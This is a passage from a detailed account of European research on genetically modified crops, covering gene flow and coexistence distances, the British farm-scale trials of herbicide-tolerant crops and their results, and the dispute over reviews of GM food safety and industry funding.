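Separating fields by distance is less effective for oilseed rape, because its seeds can survive in the soil for years and come up in later crops. Depending on soil, weather and farming methods, these volunteer plants contributed from less than 0.01 to more than 10 per cent of a harvest. Both insects and wind carry the pollen, and crossing between commercial fields sometimes reached 0.1 per cent at distances between 100 metres and a kilometre. Squire, Allnutt and colleagues (2008) measured crossing between fields up to 5 kilometres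 apart in *Factors affecting cross pollination of oilseed rape growing under UK conditions*. SIGMEA's scientists were unsure whether farmers could keep GM and conventional rape separate in the long term.

Farmers harvest sugar beet roots before the plants normally flower, so pollen hardly affects the crop. But pollen from wild and weedy beet can reach seed-production fields in Italy and France, and some of the seed from those fields grows into weeds. A gene for herbicide tolerance could spread through weed beet and make the same herbicide less effective on a neighbour's farm.

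### Mixing after harvest and biological containment

Grain can also mix after it leaves the field. A combine harvester may hold 14 to 54 kilograms of grain after the operator has run it "empty", and the first trailer of conventional maize harvested with an uncleaned machine may contain 0.4 per cent GM material. Co-Extra followed maize, wheat, soybean and rapeseed along the supply chain and identified grain elevators, where traders store and handle the crop, as the main source of accidental mixing.

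The Co-Extra team also found that companies commonly wrote a limit of about 0.1 per cent into their contracts, far below the legal 0.9 per cent. Buyers wanted a margin because samples vary and DNA tests give different results in different laboratories. These results could differ by 50 to 200 per cent of the measured GM content. Even a 50 per cent difference would mean that a load measured at 0.6 per cent in one laboratory could be measured at 0.9 per cent in another.

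This helps explain why two EU-funded projects gave different advice. SIGMEA's scientists rejected large uniform distances between fields as disproportionate, since small ones usually met the legal limit. Co-Extra's scientists concluded that farmers could keep cross-pollinating crops separate only with large distances or dedicated growing areas. Much of the disagreement depends on which limit applies, because a farmer whose buyer insists on 0.1 per cent may need a gap several times as wide as the legal limit requires.

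TRANSCONTAINER (2006–2009) tried to reduce the spread of genes by changing the plants. Its scientists produced sugar beet, grasses and poplars that did not flower. Breeders of beet and grass still need seed, so the team developed an ethanol treatment to restore flowering. This worked in tall fescue, a grass, but needed more testing in beet. The team also put genes into the chloroplasts of sugar beet, because pollen seldom carries chloroplast genes. TRANSBAC had studied these genes partly because they might pass to bacteria more easily, so reducing gene flow through pollen could increase gene flow to bacteria.

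The project judged that many crops did not need such containment because existing measures were enough, and saw more use for it in plants that produce medicines or industrial chemicals. Some groups objected to the research as "terminator technology", a name for engineering plants so that farmers cannot grow the seed from them.

### National distances and the dispute over them

In July 2003 the Commission advised member states to adopt measures no stricter than necessary to keep the GM content of harvests below 0.9 per cent. The advice was not binding, and by April 2009 fifteen states had passed their own coexistence laws. Experts from twenty member states agreed on the maize distances in the table above only in May 2010, drawing on SIGMEA's work and other trials. FoodNavigator's *Anti-mingling GM guidelines presented to wary Council* (2010) reported that ministers received them that September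 as non-binding guidance. The research informed the Commission's advice, but too late to shape most of the national laws.

SIGMEA's scientists said most European countries had adopted large fixed distances out of proportion to the risk of mixing. They warned of a domino effect, in which a farmer who cannot keep the required distance plants conventional maize instead, leaving the neighbours with less room for GM maize. Yann Devos of Ghent University and his colleagues concluded that scientific uncertainty could not explain the range of distances governments proposed. They argued that governments were also expressing different views about the future of farming.

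Rules on volunteer maize support that interpretation. Slovakia banned growing conventional maize for at least two years on land where GM maize had grown, although there was no evidence of volunteer maize in its production fields. Even in Spain, where volunteers appear every year, a study estimated that they could cause at most 0.164 per cent cross-pollination.

Phil Dale said at the 2001 Round Table that limits on seed mixing were not about safety. The same objection applies to coexistence distances, because they govern crops that the EU has already approved as safe, and 0.9 per cent is a threshold for labelling rather than a safety limit. The European Commission's *On the coexistence of genetically modified crops with conventional and organic farming* (2009) likewise describes coexistence in terms of practical choices for consumers and farmers. The objection holds for mixing between fields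 of approved maize, but a gene that spreads to wild plants can also raise an environmental question.

Large separation distances can still be justified economically. An organic farmer whose buyer rejects a load with 0.3 per cent GM content loses money even though the load needs no label. The Commission accepted this in July 2010, when it replaced its earlier advice and recognised that states might aim for less than the legal limit of 0.9 per cent. A distance of 200 metres is excessive for that limit but defensible for one of 0.1 per cent. Farmers who want to grow GM maize bear the cost. In three Spanish provinces, Bt maize had raised farmers' margins by €0 to €122 per hectare a year.

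The European Coexistence Bureau's *Best Practice Documents* report that member states had limited practical experience of checking whether coexistence measures worked, because most grew little or no GM maize commercially. In 2009 Spain had about 80 per cent of the EU's GM maize area, and farmers in the Spanish region that SIGMEA studied had been growing it without any coexistence measures.

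## The British farm-scale trials of herbicide-tolerant crops

In the Farm Scale Evaluations, a government-funded experiment that began in 1999, British farmers grew GM herbicide-tolerant crops and conventional crops side by side in more than 260 fields while ecologists counted the weeds and insects. The aim was to measure the effects of the GM crops in advance, and nobody in Britain grew GM crops commercially in the meantime. In the United States, scientists estimated how much milkweed had disappeared from maize and soybean fields only after farmers had been spraying glyphosate over herbicide-tolerant crops for more than a decade.

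### Why commercial growing waited

British farmland had been losing wildlife for decades before GM crops arrived. In *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops*, Squire, who helped to lead the trials at the Scottish Crop Research Institute, attributes much of the loss to two changes. Farmers moved from spring-sown to autumn-sown cereals in the 1970s, and they used more weedkillers, which killed a wider range of plants. Squire writes that broadleaved weeds probably had one general opportunity left to recover, in the "break" crops, such as oilseed rape, that farmers grow between years of cereals. Insects feed on these weeds, and farmland birds eat both the insects and the weed seeds.

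The herbicide-tolerant crops that companies wanted to sell in Britain were break crops. English Nature, which advised the government on conservation, and the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB), a charity, feared that spraying glyphosate or glufosinate over them would kill most of the remaining weeds. In response, the government invited bids to study the question and agreed with SCIMAC, an industry body for biotechnology and seed companies, that commercial growing would wait for the results. In a September 2000 commentary in *Science*, Les Firbank, who coordinated the trials, and Frank Forcella linked the delay to the decline in farmland wildlife.

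The voluntary agreement benefited both the government and the companies. Under EU law, a government needed "justifiable reasons" to ban an approved crop, and in 1999 Britain had no measurements of the effect it was worried about. The companies avoided a ban of unknown length and got a test their crops might pass. Britain signed neither of the ministers' declarations of June 1999, but its farmers were under a separate halt, which had an end date and was tied to a specific research question.

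The trials compared two complete ways of growing a crop: a GM variety with the weedkiller it tolerates, used as the manufacturer recommended, and a conventional variety with whatever the farmer normally sprayed. They did not test whether the inserted genes were safe. As Firbank and colleagues (2003) explain in *An introduction to the farm-scale evaluations*, several of the crops had already cleared most of the regulatory hurdles, and smaller experiments had suggested that the gene itself had little or no ecological effect.

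Three public research institutes ran the trials, overseen by a government-appointed steering committee. edie's *Membership of GM scientific committee announced* lists ecologists from the RSPB, English Nature and the Game Conservancy Trust among its members. The bodies that had raised the concern therefore had a say in how the scientists tested it. The campaign groups that objected to the Commission's planned round table on coexistence complained that they lacked such influence. Greenpeace, which opposed the crops, put the cost of the trials to taxpayers at over £5.5 million.

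### The split fields

The experiment covered beet, maize, spring oilseed rape and winter oilseed rape, which farmers sow in autumn. *Automated Discovery of Food Webs from Ecological Data Using Logic-Based Machine Learning* lists 66 fields of beet, 68 of maize, 67 of spring rape and 65 of winter rape, 266 in all. Individual analyses use fewer fields because some counts are missing or too low. The spring sowings were spread over 2000, 2001 and 2002 so that one unusual summer could not determine the result.

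The scientists divided each field in two and chose at random which half would grow the GM crop. The two halves had the same farmer, weather and cropping history, and usually similar soil, so a consistent difference between them probably came from how each was managed. Perry, Rothery and colleagues, who worked out the statistics, treated each crop as a separate experiment. The null hypothesis, which the scientists tried to disprove, was that managing the GM crop and managing a comparable conventional crop had the same effect on the abundance and diversity of farmland wildlife.

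Gray, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Ecological plasticity governs ecosystem services in multilayer networks*, describe much of the sampling. The field teams sampled along lines running up to 32 metres into the crop from the edge of the field. To measure the seedbank, the living weed seeds in the soil, they took soil before sowing and after harvest, spread it in greenhouse trays and counted the seedlings that came up over 18 weeks. Traps on the ground caught the seed rain, the seeds that weeds shed during the season. The teams caught beetles in sunken cups, slugs and snails in baited traps, and smaller insects with a suction sampler, and they also counted bees and butterflies. Giles (2005), in *Transgenic crops take another knock*, reports that they counted about a million weeds and two million insects in all.

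The trials did not count birds. A single field is too small for a bird population, so any conclusion about birds assumes that less food leads to fewer birds, which the trials could not test.

Protesters damaged some of the fields. Squire says that the trials lost very little data and never came close to having too few fields for the comparison. The teams planned to carry on measuring at the few sites that protesters damaged repeatedly. The farmers suffered more, and some had their property attacked. Routine tests also found that some of the companies' GM seed contained small amounts of other GM seed with an antibiotic resistance gene. Opponents demanded that the government end the trials, but it did not.

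### Reading a treatment ratio

The scientists reported most results as a treatment ratio, R, the count in the GM half divided by the count in the conventional half. An R of 1 means no difference, and an R of 0.5 means half as many in the GM crop. They did not simply add up all the fields, because a few very weedy ones would then have dominated the total. They calculated

d = average over all fields of [log₁₀(GM count) − log₁₀(conventional count)]

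R = 10^d

A field with 50 weeds against 100 then counts the same as a field with 500 against 1,000, because the ratio is 0.5 in both.

Firbank, Rothery and colleagues (2006) report in *Effects of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant cropping systems on weed seedbanks* that, a year after the trial beet was sown, the top 15 centimetres of soil typically held 1,861 weed seeds per square metre in the GM halves and 2,367 in the conventional halves. This gives R = 1,861 / 2,367 = 0.79, or 21 per cent fewer seeds after GM beet. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data, is 0.67 to 0.92. It excludes 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

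The effect in beet is less certain because the future GM halves already had fewer seeds before sowing, with an R of 0.89. That gap was not statistically significant and may have been due to chance in where the scientists took their samples. If it was real, it accounts for about half of the later difference. The effect of the GM system is clearer in spring rape, where the two halves started almost equal, with an R of 0.99, and R fell to 0.78 a year later.

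The confidence interval can also be used to estimate how small an effect the trial could detect. By the same power calculation as for the rats, about sixty beet fields gave an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent fall in the seedbank or a 25 per cent rise. With only ten fields, the seedbank would have had to fall by more than 40 per cent for the same chance of detection. The design was therefore sensitive enough to detect moderate changes in common weeds, although critics attacked it throughout the trials and Squire remembers even some fellow scientists regretting it. It had less power for scarce species, whose counts varied more.

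### The results for each crop

The Royal Society's journal *Philosophical Transactions* published the results for the three spring-sown crops on 16 October 2003. The winter rape results followed in March 2005. In the table, the weed figures for the spring crops come from *Weeds in fields with contrasting conventional and genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops* (Heard, Hawes and colleagues, 2003), and those for winter rape come from *Effects on weed and invertebrate abundance and diversity of herbicide management* (Bohan and colleagues, 2005). Biomass is the total weight of weeds late in the season.

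| Crop | Weed biomass in the GM half | Weed seed rain in the GM half | Bees and butterflies in the GM half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beet | One third to one sixth of conventional | One third to one sixth | Fewer of both |
| Spring rape | One third to one sixth | One third to one sixth | Fewer butterflies |
| Maize | 82% more | 87% more | No overall reduction |
| Winter rape | Broadleaved weeds one third; grasses three times as much | Broadleaved weeds one third; grasses almost five times as much | Bees down by half and butterflies by up to two thirds |

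The timing of the spraying explains the results for beet and spring rape. Farmers spray conventional crops mostly around sowing, which kills the first and largest flush of weeds, but later weeds survive beneath the crop and set seed. With a herbicide-tolerant crop, farmers can wait until the later weeds are up and kill them along with the early ones. GM beet therefore had about five times as many weeds as conventional beet after the first conventional spraying, and had fewer only after farmers sprayed it too.

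In beet and spring rape, the loss of weeds affected some of the insects that depend on them. In *Invertebrate responses to the management of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant and conventional spring crops*, Haughton, Champion and colleagues (2003) found fewer butterflies in both GM crops and fewer bees in GM beet. Most of the larger groups of insects and spiders showed no difference. Springtails, tiny soil animals that feed on decaying matter, were more common in all three GM crops, presumably because weeds killed late in the season leave more dead material on the ground. In a companion paper, Brooks and colleagues (2003) reported that effects on ground-living invertebrates were evenly balanced between increases and decreases.

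A bee or butterfly can fly from one half of a field to the other in seconds, so these counts show where the insects chose to feed. Haughton and colleagues point out that populations would fall only if farmers adopted the crops widely enough to remove food over large areas. The evidence on weeds is stronger, because weeds stay in place and leave seed for later years.

Firbank and colleagues returned to nearly all the fields for two years, while farmers grew conventional crops on both halves. After spring rape, the seedbank ratio was 0.78 in the first year and 0.80 in the second. After beet, it rose from 0.79 to 0.95 and the difference was no longer significant, for reasons the team could not identify. After maize, it rose from 1.23 to 1.33. The extra samples changed the finding of the 2003 papers, which had detected no effect of GM maize on the seedbank. The team expected the differences after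 rape and maize to widen each time the crop was grown again, provided farmers kept managing it as in the trials.

Winter rape was the most important of the four crops because British farmers grew far more of it than of spring rape. Bohan and colleagues found about as many weeds in total in both halves, but of different types. Glufosinate controlled broadleaved weeds better than grasses, and the grasses spread. The change lasted at least two years. Bayer, which owned the crop, replied that the largest falls in bees and butterflies came in July, just before harvest, when the field had little for them to feed on anyway. That is a fair point about the insects, but it does not apply to the two-thirds fall in broadleaved weed seed. David Gibbons of the RSPB, who sat on the steering committee, told Giles that he would be concerned for birds such as sparrows and bullfinches if farmers grew the crop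 commercially.

### Atrazine and the maize result

GM maize did well in the comparison because the herbicides used on conventional maize left so few weeds. Most farmers had sprayed the conventional halves of their fields with atrazine or another triazine herbicide, which persists in the soil and keeps killing seedlings. The EU was already withdrawing atrazine because it contaminates groundwater, and the Commission adopted the formal decision to withdraw it on 10 March 2004. Opponents of the GM maize argued that the trial had compared it with a method that farmers would soon have to give up.

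This was a serious objection because the ratio depends on the weeds in both halves of the field. GM maize had 82 per cent more weed biomass than conventional maize. If weed biomass in conventional maize rose by 82 per cent without atrazine, the GM crop's advantage would disappear even though the GM crop itself had not changed.

Joe Perry and other members of the research team answered in *Nature* in March 2004. They grouped the maize fields by what the farmer had sprayed on the conventional half, then examined those where triazines had been applied less aggressively or not at all. They concluded that a triazine ban would reduce but not remove the benefit of GM maize. Each comparison was still between two halves of one field, so differences in soil or weather between farms could not easily explain the remaining benefit.

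Critics replied that few farmers in the trials had done without triazines, so the reanalysis rested on a small number of fields. The scientists also had not assigned these farmers their weedkillers at random, and farmers who already managed without atrazine may have had fewer weeds to deal with. Nobody knew what the other farmers would use after the ban. The GM crop would have kept its advantage if they switched to a weedkiller as effective as atrazine, but could have lost it if the replacement killed fewer weeds. The House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee reported in the same week that the maize trials were no longer relevant and called for new trials comparing the GM crop with maize grown without atrazine.

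The reanalysis found that GM maize was more likely than not to remain the weedier crop, but did not establish by how much. Squire, writing after the first results, called the question a subject for further study. Schütte, Eckerstorfer and colleagues (2017) noted in *Herbicide resistance and biodiversity* that the EU was also due to phase out glufosinate, the weedkiller used on the GM maize, by September 2017 because it can harm reproduction.

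### Would any good weedkiller have failed?

Some plant scientists objected that the trials had measured the effects of efficient weed control, not of genetic modification. Thorough hoeing also removes the weeds that insects and birds feed on. To isolate the effect of genetic modification, the researchers would have had to spray a GM crop and a matched conventional crop with the same herbicide, which is possible where breeders have produced herbicide tolerance without genetic modification. The critics expected such a trial to find little difference.

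The weedkillers probably caused the effects, and the research team agreed that they had. The maize result supports this, because the conventional maize was treated with a more thorough weedkiller and was worse for wildlife. The trials therefore give no reason to consider GM crops in general bad for wildlife. But English Nature and the RSPB had asked whether these particular crops, sprayed as the companies recommended, would remove more weeds from British fields. Three of the four crops did, at least for broadleaved weeds.

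The more awkward part of the objection is about fairness, since nobody had made farmers run a national experiment before they switched to autumn-sown cereals or adopted atrazine. *Responses of plants and invertebrate trophic groups to contrasting herbicide regimes* (Hawes and colleagues, 2003) reported that the numbers of some groups of invertebrates differed up to tenfold between crop species, while GM herbicide management had relatively small effects. A government that wanted more insects in fields could have achieved more by influencing what farmers grew. Chris Pollock, who chaired the steering committee, drew a similar lesson and hoped the data would help in managing other changes in farming.

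Supporters of the crops also argued that farmers could compensate, for example by leaving some weeds unsprayed, since herbicide tolerance lets them choose when to spray. The trials could not test this, because the farmers followed the manufacturers' recommendations. Squire doubted that many would do it voluntarily, because they had adopted every earlier improvement in weed control. American figures cited by Schütte and colleagues give his doubt some support. The weight of weedkiller used per hectare rose by 64 per cent on herbicide-tolerant soybean between 1998 and 2013, compared with 19 per cent on conventional soybean. Weight is a crude measure, since some products work at much lower doses than others, but the trend does not suggest that farmers used their choice of when to spray to spare weeds.

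The scientists did not measure yield either, so the results cannot show how much food production a given number of weeds would cost.

People's opinions of the experiment changed with its findings. Green groups had called it biased towards industry before the results appeared in October 2003, but then cited it. After the results, 114 scientists wrote to the prime minister, Tony Blair, to deplore the hostile headlines about GM crops. Hunter reported in *GM trial results reverberate* that supporters and opponents elsewhere in Europe were both using the mixed results to argue their case. Squire suspected that fewer people would have praised the team's competence if the same work had shown the GM crops doing well.

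### The decision on Chardon LL

The Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment (ACRE), the government's scientific advisers on GM crops, gave its opinion on 13 January 2004. FoodNavigator's *GM crops to hit wildlife, says advisory body* (2004) quotes its conclusion that growing GM beet and spring rape as in the trials "would result in adverse effects on arable weed populations", which would in turn affect farmland birds. ACRE found no such harm from GM maize compared with conventional maize, but it too recognised that withdrawing atrazine could change the comparison.

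The environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, followed this advice on 9 March. Britain would oppose the commercial growing of GM beet and spring rape anywhere in the EU if farmers managed them as in the trials. It agreed in principle to the commercial growing of the maize, a Bayer cattle-feed variety called Chardon LL. This variety contained the T25 insertion that the EU had approved in April 1998, so it did not need a new vote in Brussels. It still needed a place on the national list of seed varieties and approval for the use of glufosinate on it.

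Beckett attached several conditions. Farmers had to grow the maize as in the trials, or in another way that would not harm wildlife. Bayer had to monitor how weedkiller use on conventional maize changed and submit new evidence when the EU approval came up for renewal in October 2006. Before anyone planted the crop, the government wanted rules on coexistence and a scheme to compensate conventional and organic farmers for losses from cross-pollination. The GM industry would have to pay for that scheme.

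On 31 March Bayer gave up trying to sell Chardon LL in Britain. The company said the conditions meant an open-ended wait, after which a variety already five years old would no longer be worth selling.

The wildlife results explain why the government turned against GM beet and spring rape. ACRE based its opinion on them, and Beckett refused the crops only under the management tested in the trials. It is less clear whether the crops would have reached British fields without these results. They would still have needed support from other member states, and most participants in GM Nation?, the government's public debate of 2003, had been hostile. The results did not turn the British government against GM products in general, since it voted for Bt11 sweet corn seven weeks after Beckett's announcement.

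The results for maize were favourable, so they cannot be the reason. Bayer blamed both the conditions and the delay, and the dates partly support this. The government did not expect any planting before spring 2005, and the EU approval ran out in October 2006. Bayer could expect two growing seasons at most, and would have to pay into a compensation fund of unknown size. Seed companies replace their varieties every few years, so the years spent on the trials had already used up much of Chardon LL's commercial life. The conditions would have been easier to accept without that delay.

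Only one of the conditions, the monitoring of weedkillers, arose from doubts about the trial data. The compensation scheme was probably the more expensive demand. It dealt with economic losses, which the trials had not been designed to study, so better evidence on atrazine would not have removed it.

Bayer's explanation also leaves out weak demand, which a company withdrawing a product has a motive to play down by blaming regulation. Farmers elsewhere in the EU had hardly taken up T25 maize since 1998, although no farm-scale trials had delayed it there. In 2005 Bayer told Giles that it did not intend to apply to sell its winter rape in Europe, though North American farmers already grew it widely. The conditions seem to have been the immediate cause of the withdrawal, but Bayer might have gone ahead despite them if it had expected a large market.

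### Later uses of the data

The official data catalogue still lists the counts under *Farm scale evaluations of herbicide tolerant genetically modified crops*. Ecologists have used them mainly for questions unrelated to GM crops, since few countries have such detailed counts from so many working farms. *Automated Discovery of Food Webs* (2011) describes a computer program that used the insect counts to infer which species eat which. Gray and colleagues studied ground beetles in 374 half-fields and found signs that many switch between eating weed seeds and eating slugs, depending on what is available. This matters to farmers who hope beetles can replace some of their weedkiller.

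*Dedicated biomass crops can enhance biodiversity in the arable landscape* compares 255 of the trial fields with plantations of energy crops. *Combining a weed traits database with a population dynamics model* uses weed data from the winter rape fields to test predictions about which species thrive under modern farming. *The contribution of spatial mass effects to plant diversity in arable fields* (2019) uses data only from the conventional half of each field.

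## Reviews of the whole body of research and the dispute over them

The best-known summary of the EU's research on GMOs is one sentence in the European Commission's 2010 volume. According to that sentence, the main conclusion from more than 130 projects is that biotechnology, and GMOs in particular, "are not per se more risky than e.g. conventional plant breeding technologies".

The Commission had made a stronger statement in 2001. In the news release that SeedQuest reprinted, it said that more precise technology and greater regulatory scrutiny "probably make them even safer than conventional plants and foods". This covered only GM plants that companies had already developed and marketed, and that had gone through the usual risk assessment. Because the claim rests partly on regulatory scrutiny, it does not support reducing that scrutiny for later crops.

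The 2010 sentence is the judgement of the three editors who signed the chapter containing it, Ioannis Economidis, Danuta Cichocka and Jens Högel. The rest of the volume consists mainly of project summaries and introductions by invited scientists. The editors did not grade the studies by quality or pool their results, and many of the projects had not compared the risks of GM and conventional crops. Under a legal notice at the front, the authors are solely responsible for the views expressed, which do not necessarily reflect those of the Commission. The editors were less careful on the next page, where they wrote that biotechnology "is not more risky than alternative technologies", without "per se".

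### Three different claims about safety

The words "per se" matter because people use the sentence to support three different claims:

- Genetic modification as a technique carries no special risk compared with conventional breeding.
- The GM crops that scientists have tested so far are as safe as their conventional counterparts.
- Any GM crop that someone develops in future will be safe.

Read literally, the 2010 sentence is about the technique and the 2001 statement is about crops already on the market. Neither covers future crops, and SAFOTEST's rice with the poisonous kidney bean lectin shows that not every GM crop is safe.

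There is good evidence that genetic engineering carries no special risk. The US National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) cites a 2004 American review, which found that every breeding method can have unintended effects and that genetic engineering falls within the range of conventional methods. In the 1980s, for example, Sweden banned a conventionally bred potato because it contained too much of a natural toxin. A 2002 review found no new categories of risk from genetic engineering, but added that specific traits can pose unique risks whichever method introduces them.

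The claim that the tested crops are safe is easier to defend for food than for wildlife. In the farm-scale trials, the management of three of the four GM crops reduced weeds that wildlife needs. Most of the reviews, and most of the dispute, are about food.

### What the reviewers did and found

Alessandro Nicolia and colleagues collected 1,783 publications from 2002 to 2012 for *An overview of the last 10 years of genetically engineered crop safety research* (2014). They sorted and described the publications without combining their results statistically, and concluded that research had not detected any significant hazard directly connected with the use of GM crops. The list includes reviews and opinions as well as experiments, so the number of publications, which supporters of GM crops often quote, is a poor measure of the evidence.

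The National Academies went further. They appointed a committee of 20 people from different disciplines, who heard 80 speakers, read more than 700 comments and documents from the public, and examined over 900 publications. American foundations and the US Department of Agriculture paid for the study. The committee agreed that standard feeding trials use too few animals to detect many real differences, and it also looked at three other kinds of evidence:

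- chemical comparisons of GM crops with similar conventional ones
- records of livestock health from before and after GM feed came into use
- trends in human disease in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, and in Britain and western Europe, where they ate much less of it

None of these showed a higher risk to health from the GM foods on sale. The committee also found no sign of an effect in rates of cancer, obesity, kidney disease, autism or food allergy. Comparing countries could reveal only a fairly large effect, because their diets and medical diagnosis also differ, and the committee acknowledged several sources of bias in the data. It said that any new food, GM or not, might have subtle effects that careful study would miss. It found no conclusive evidence that GM crops had caused environmental problems, though it left open how far glyphosate had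 contributed to the monarch butterfly's decline.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive risk assessment revealed some physiological indicators responding to various GM-crop consumption*, pooled numerical results from separate studies. They screened 3,139 articles and kept 58 on GM maize, rice and soybean, most of which reported 13-week trials on rats. The 58 include SAFOTEST trials and one from G-TwYST, but not Séralini's study or the GRACE trials. Many of the 58 came from Chinese public institutes and from Monsanto.

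Pooling studies makes much smaller effects detectable. Across 25 articles, animals fed GM maize had livers that were 0.11 standard deviations heavier relative to body weight (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.19). The width of that interval implies that the pooled data had about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size. A single trial with ten rats per group would need a difference of 1.25 standard deviations to have the same chance.

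Wang and colleagues also reported higher blood sugar after nutritionally altered GM maize, though still within the safe range, and heavier kidneys after nutritionally altered GM rice. None of the trials reported diseased organs. With 25 measures and three crops, there were up to 75 main comparisons. Chance alone would make about four significant, so a few small differences are not surprising. The explanation for the liver result is less convincing. They traced the result to two studies and showed that the increase in females was no longer significant without them, but leaving out the studies that contribute most to a difference will always shrink it.

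Pooling studies can also hide harm from a single crop. If one of the 25 maize studies had tested a crop that raised liver weight by one standard deviation, and the others had found no effect, the average would rise by only about 0.04 standard deviations, which would probably go unnoticed. The pooled result is therefore better evidence about GM crops in general than about any one crop.

The newest study of human populations is much weaker. In *Genetically modified foods and human health*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the year cancer trends changed in each of 27 countries with the year that country first authorised GM products for sale. They found no consistent link. But the authorisation year is a poor measure of how much GM food people ate, and the study uses 2004 for most of its EU countries, although the EU approved GM soybeans for import in 1996.

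The method is also biased. The data run from 1990 to 2020, so a change that occurs at a random time will fall, on average, in 2005. Even random changes will therefore tend to come after authorisation in countries that authorised early and before it in countries that authorised late. The results follow this pattern. For all cancers together, the change came on average 6.9 years after authorisation in countries that authorised before 2005, and 14.2 years before it in those that authorised in 2015 or later. The study is poor evidence of either safety or harm.

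### The "no consensus" statement

Angelika Hilbeck, who had run the lacewing experiments, later chaired the European Network of Scientists for Social and Environmental Responsibility (ENSSER), a group critical of GM crops. In 2013 the network published a statement, which more than 300 scientists, physicians and legal experts had signed by December. Hilbeck, Binimelis and colleagues (2015) published it in a journal as *No scientific consensus on GMO safety*. They say that the evidence is too scarce and contradictory to establish that GM crops are either safe or harmful.

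Hilbeck and colleagues criticise the use of the Commission's 2010 volume as proof that GM food is safe. They point out that the chapter on SAFOTEST refers to only five published feeding studies, none of which tested a GM food on the market or lasted more than 90 days. This criticism is fair when the volume is cited as evidence of the long-term safety of GM food, but it has little bearing on the volume's research on insects, soil and gene flow. They also took the EU's and France's calls for long-term studies as a sign that the question was still open. That objection is weaker now that GRACE and G-TwYST have reported their longer trials.

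Hilbeck and colleagues also object to the argument that Americans have eaten trillions of GM meals without ill effects. They write that nobody had run epidemiological studies of people who ate GM food, and that without labels in North America, nobody could tell who had eaten it. The National Academies' comparison of countries only partly addresses this objection because it does not track individuals.

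Several official bodies had been more cautious than supporters suggested. An expert panel of the Royal Society of Canada called it "scientifically unjustifiable" to presume GM foods safe without rigorous testing, and the British Medical Association said many questions remained unanswered. Both reports were published before 2005, so they can't show what scientists thought of the later trials. Hilbeck and colleagues also cite two international agreements under which governments assess GM products case by case. But a government that requires a test for each new crop can still accept that the crops that passed are safe.

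Kevin Folta, an American plant scientist, replied in a mocking blog post, *We Declare No Consensus!* (2015). He listed scientific organisations that consider GM crops as safe as conventionally bred ones, and described Hilbeck and her colleagues as academics, activists and campaigners who already publicly opposed the technology. Their opposition is a reason to check their arguments, but it doesn't show that the arguments are wrong. Both sides cite the American Medical Association. Folta counts it among the bodies that call the safety record outstanding, while Hilbeck and her colleagues quote its scientific council on "a small potential for adverse events". These positions are compatible, because a good record so far does not rule out a problem with some other crop.

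Like ENSSER, the National Academies' committee refused to make sweeping statements about GM crops. The main disagreement is about the crops already on sale. Hilbeck and colleagues cite a review that found an "equilibrium" between research groups that considered GM products safe and groups that still had serious concerns. Counting groups gives a small, badly controlled trial the same weight as a large one. Another count, by researchers who were themselves worried about industry influence, produced a very different result.

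### Funding and affiliation

Diels, Cunha and colleagues (2011), in *Association of financial or professional conflict of interest to research outcomes*, examined 94 articles on the health risks or nutritional value of GM products. In 41 of them, at least one author worked for, or had another professional tie to, a company with an interest in the product, and all 41 reached favourable conclusions. Of the other 53, 39 were favourable, 12 unfavourable and 2 neutral. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

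This is a good reason to distrust a literature written only by companies, but favourable articles still outnumbered unfavourable ones by about three to one when no author had such a tie. The unfavourable category also included crops that were not harmful but failed to deliver a promised nutritional benefit. The pattern could come from biased interpretation or from companies not publishing bad results. It could also arise because companies mostly test products close to sale, after dropping the failures, whereas public scientists also test experimental plants such as Pusztai's potatoes. The study found no link between company funding alone and results, but only six articles clearly had such funding, too few for a useful test.

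*Conflicts of Interest in GM Bt Crop Efficacy and Durability Studies* (Guillemaud, Lombaert and Bourguet, 2016) used a larger sample of 672 articles. These were about whether Bt crops control pests and whether pests become resistant, not about safety. The table covers the 579 articles for which the team could establish whether there was a company tie, and shows how many reached conclusions favourable to the companies.

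| Subject of the article | Company author or funding | No company tie |
|---|---|---|
| How well the crop controls pests | 81 of 117 (69%) | 57 of 105 (54%) |
| How long the control lasts | 42 of 112 (38%) | 69 of 245 (28%) |
| Both | 123 of 229 (54%) | 126 of 350 (36%) |

Articles with company ties were more often favourable on both subjects. They were also more often about pest control, where most results are good, and this choice of subject accounts for more than a third of the overall gap. Money can therefore influence a literature by affecting which questions scientists study, even without distorting any single result. Sanchez had earlier found ties in about a quarter of articles and considered this too few to be a serious problem. Guillemaud and colleagues point out that Sanchez worked for ChileBio, which GM seed companies fund.

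The National Academies recommended public funding for follow-up studies whenever a reasonably designed early trial gives unclear results. Hilbeck and colleagues had complained that such follow-ups were missing. GRACE and G-TwYST were publicly funded follow-up trials, and their results agreed with the companies' own.

### Access to patented seed

Scientists testing a GM crop need its seed and, for a proper comparison, seed of a closely related conventional variety. Companies hold patents on the GM seed, and their contracts with buyers have often forbidden research. Hilbeck and colleagues write that companies refused material to researchers who would not sign agreements giving the company unacceptable control over publication. In 2009, 26 American specialists in maize insects made a similar complaint to the EPA. Their complaint is harder to dismiss because many of them worked with the industry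 and did not oppose GM crops.

The American seed industry responded that year with principles meant to let public scientists study seed already on sale. Access was never completely closed, since Séralini's group, GRACE and G-TwYST all obtained commercial GM maize, but these examples do not show how many studies scientists gave up or never proposed. The National Academies found that researchers disagreed about whether patents help or hinder the exchange of knowledge between universities and industry.

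### Whether past results should lower the requirements for the next crop

Some scientists think decades without evidence of harm should make approval easier. Marc Van Montagu wrote in the Commission's 2010 volume that "science can certify the existence of danger, but not its absence", so opponents can always ask for another study. He also argued that expensive safety dossiers favour multinational companies over public institutes and small firms. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Twenty-year review* (2013) describes a study by a former US official and a Dow scientist, who concluded that genetic modification disrupts a crop's composition less than traditional breeding. Dow would benefit from lighter testing, but the finding agrees with the National Academies' view of the technique.

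Hilbeck and colleagues want regulators to assess every GM crop before its release and to act with precaution where the science is uncertain. A short calculation shows what a run of null results can contribute. If a share p of all GM crops were harmful, the probability that n randomly chosen crops would all be harmless is

(1 − p)ⁿ

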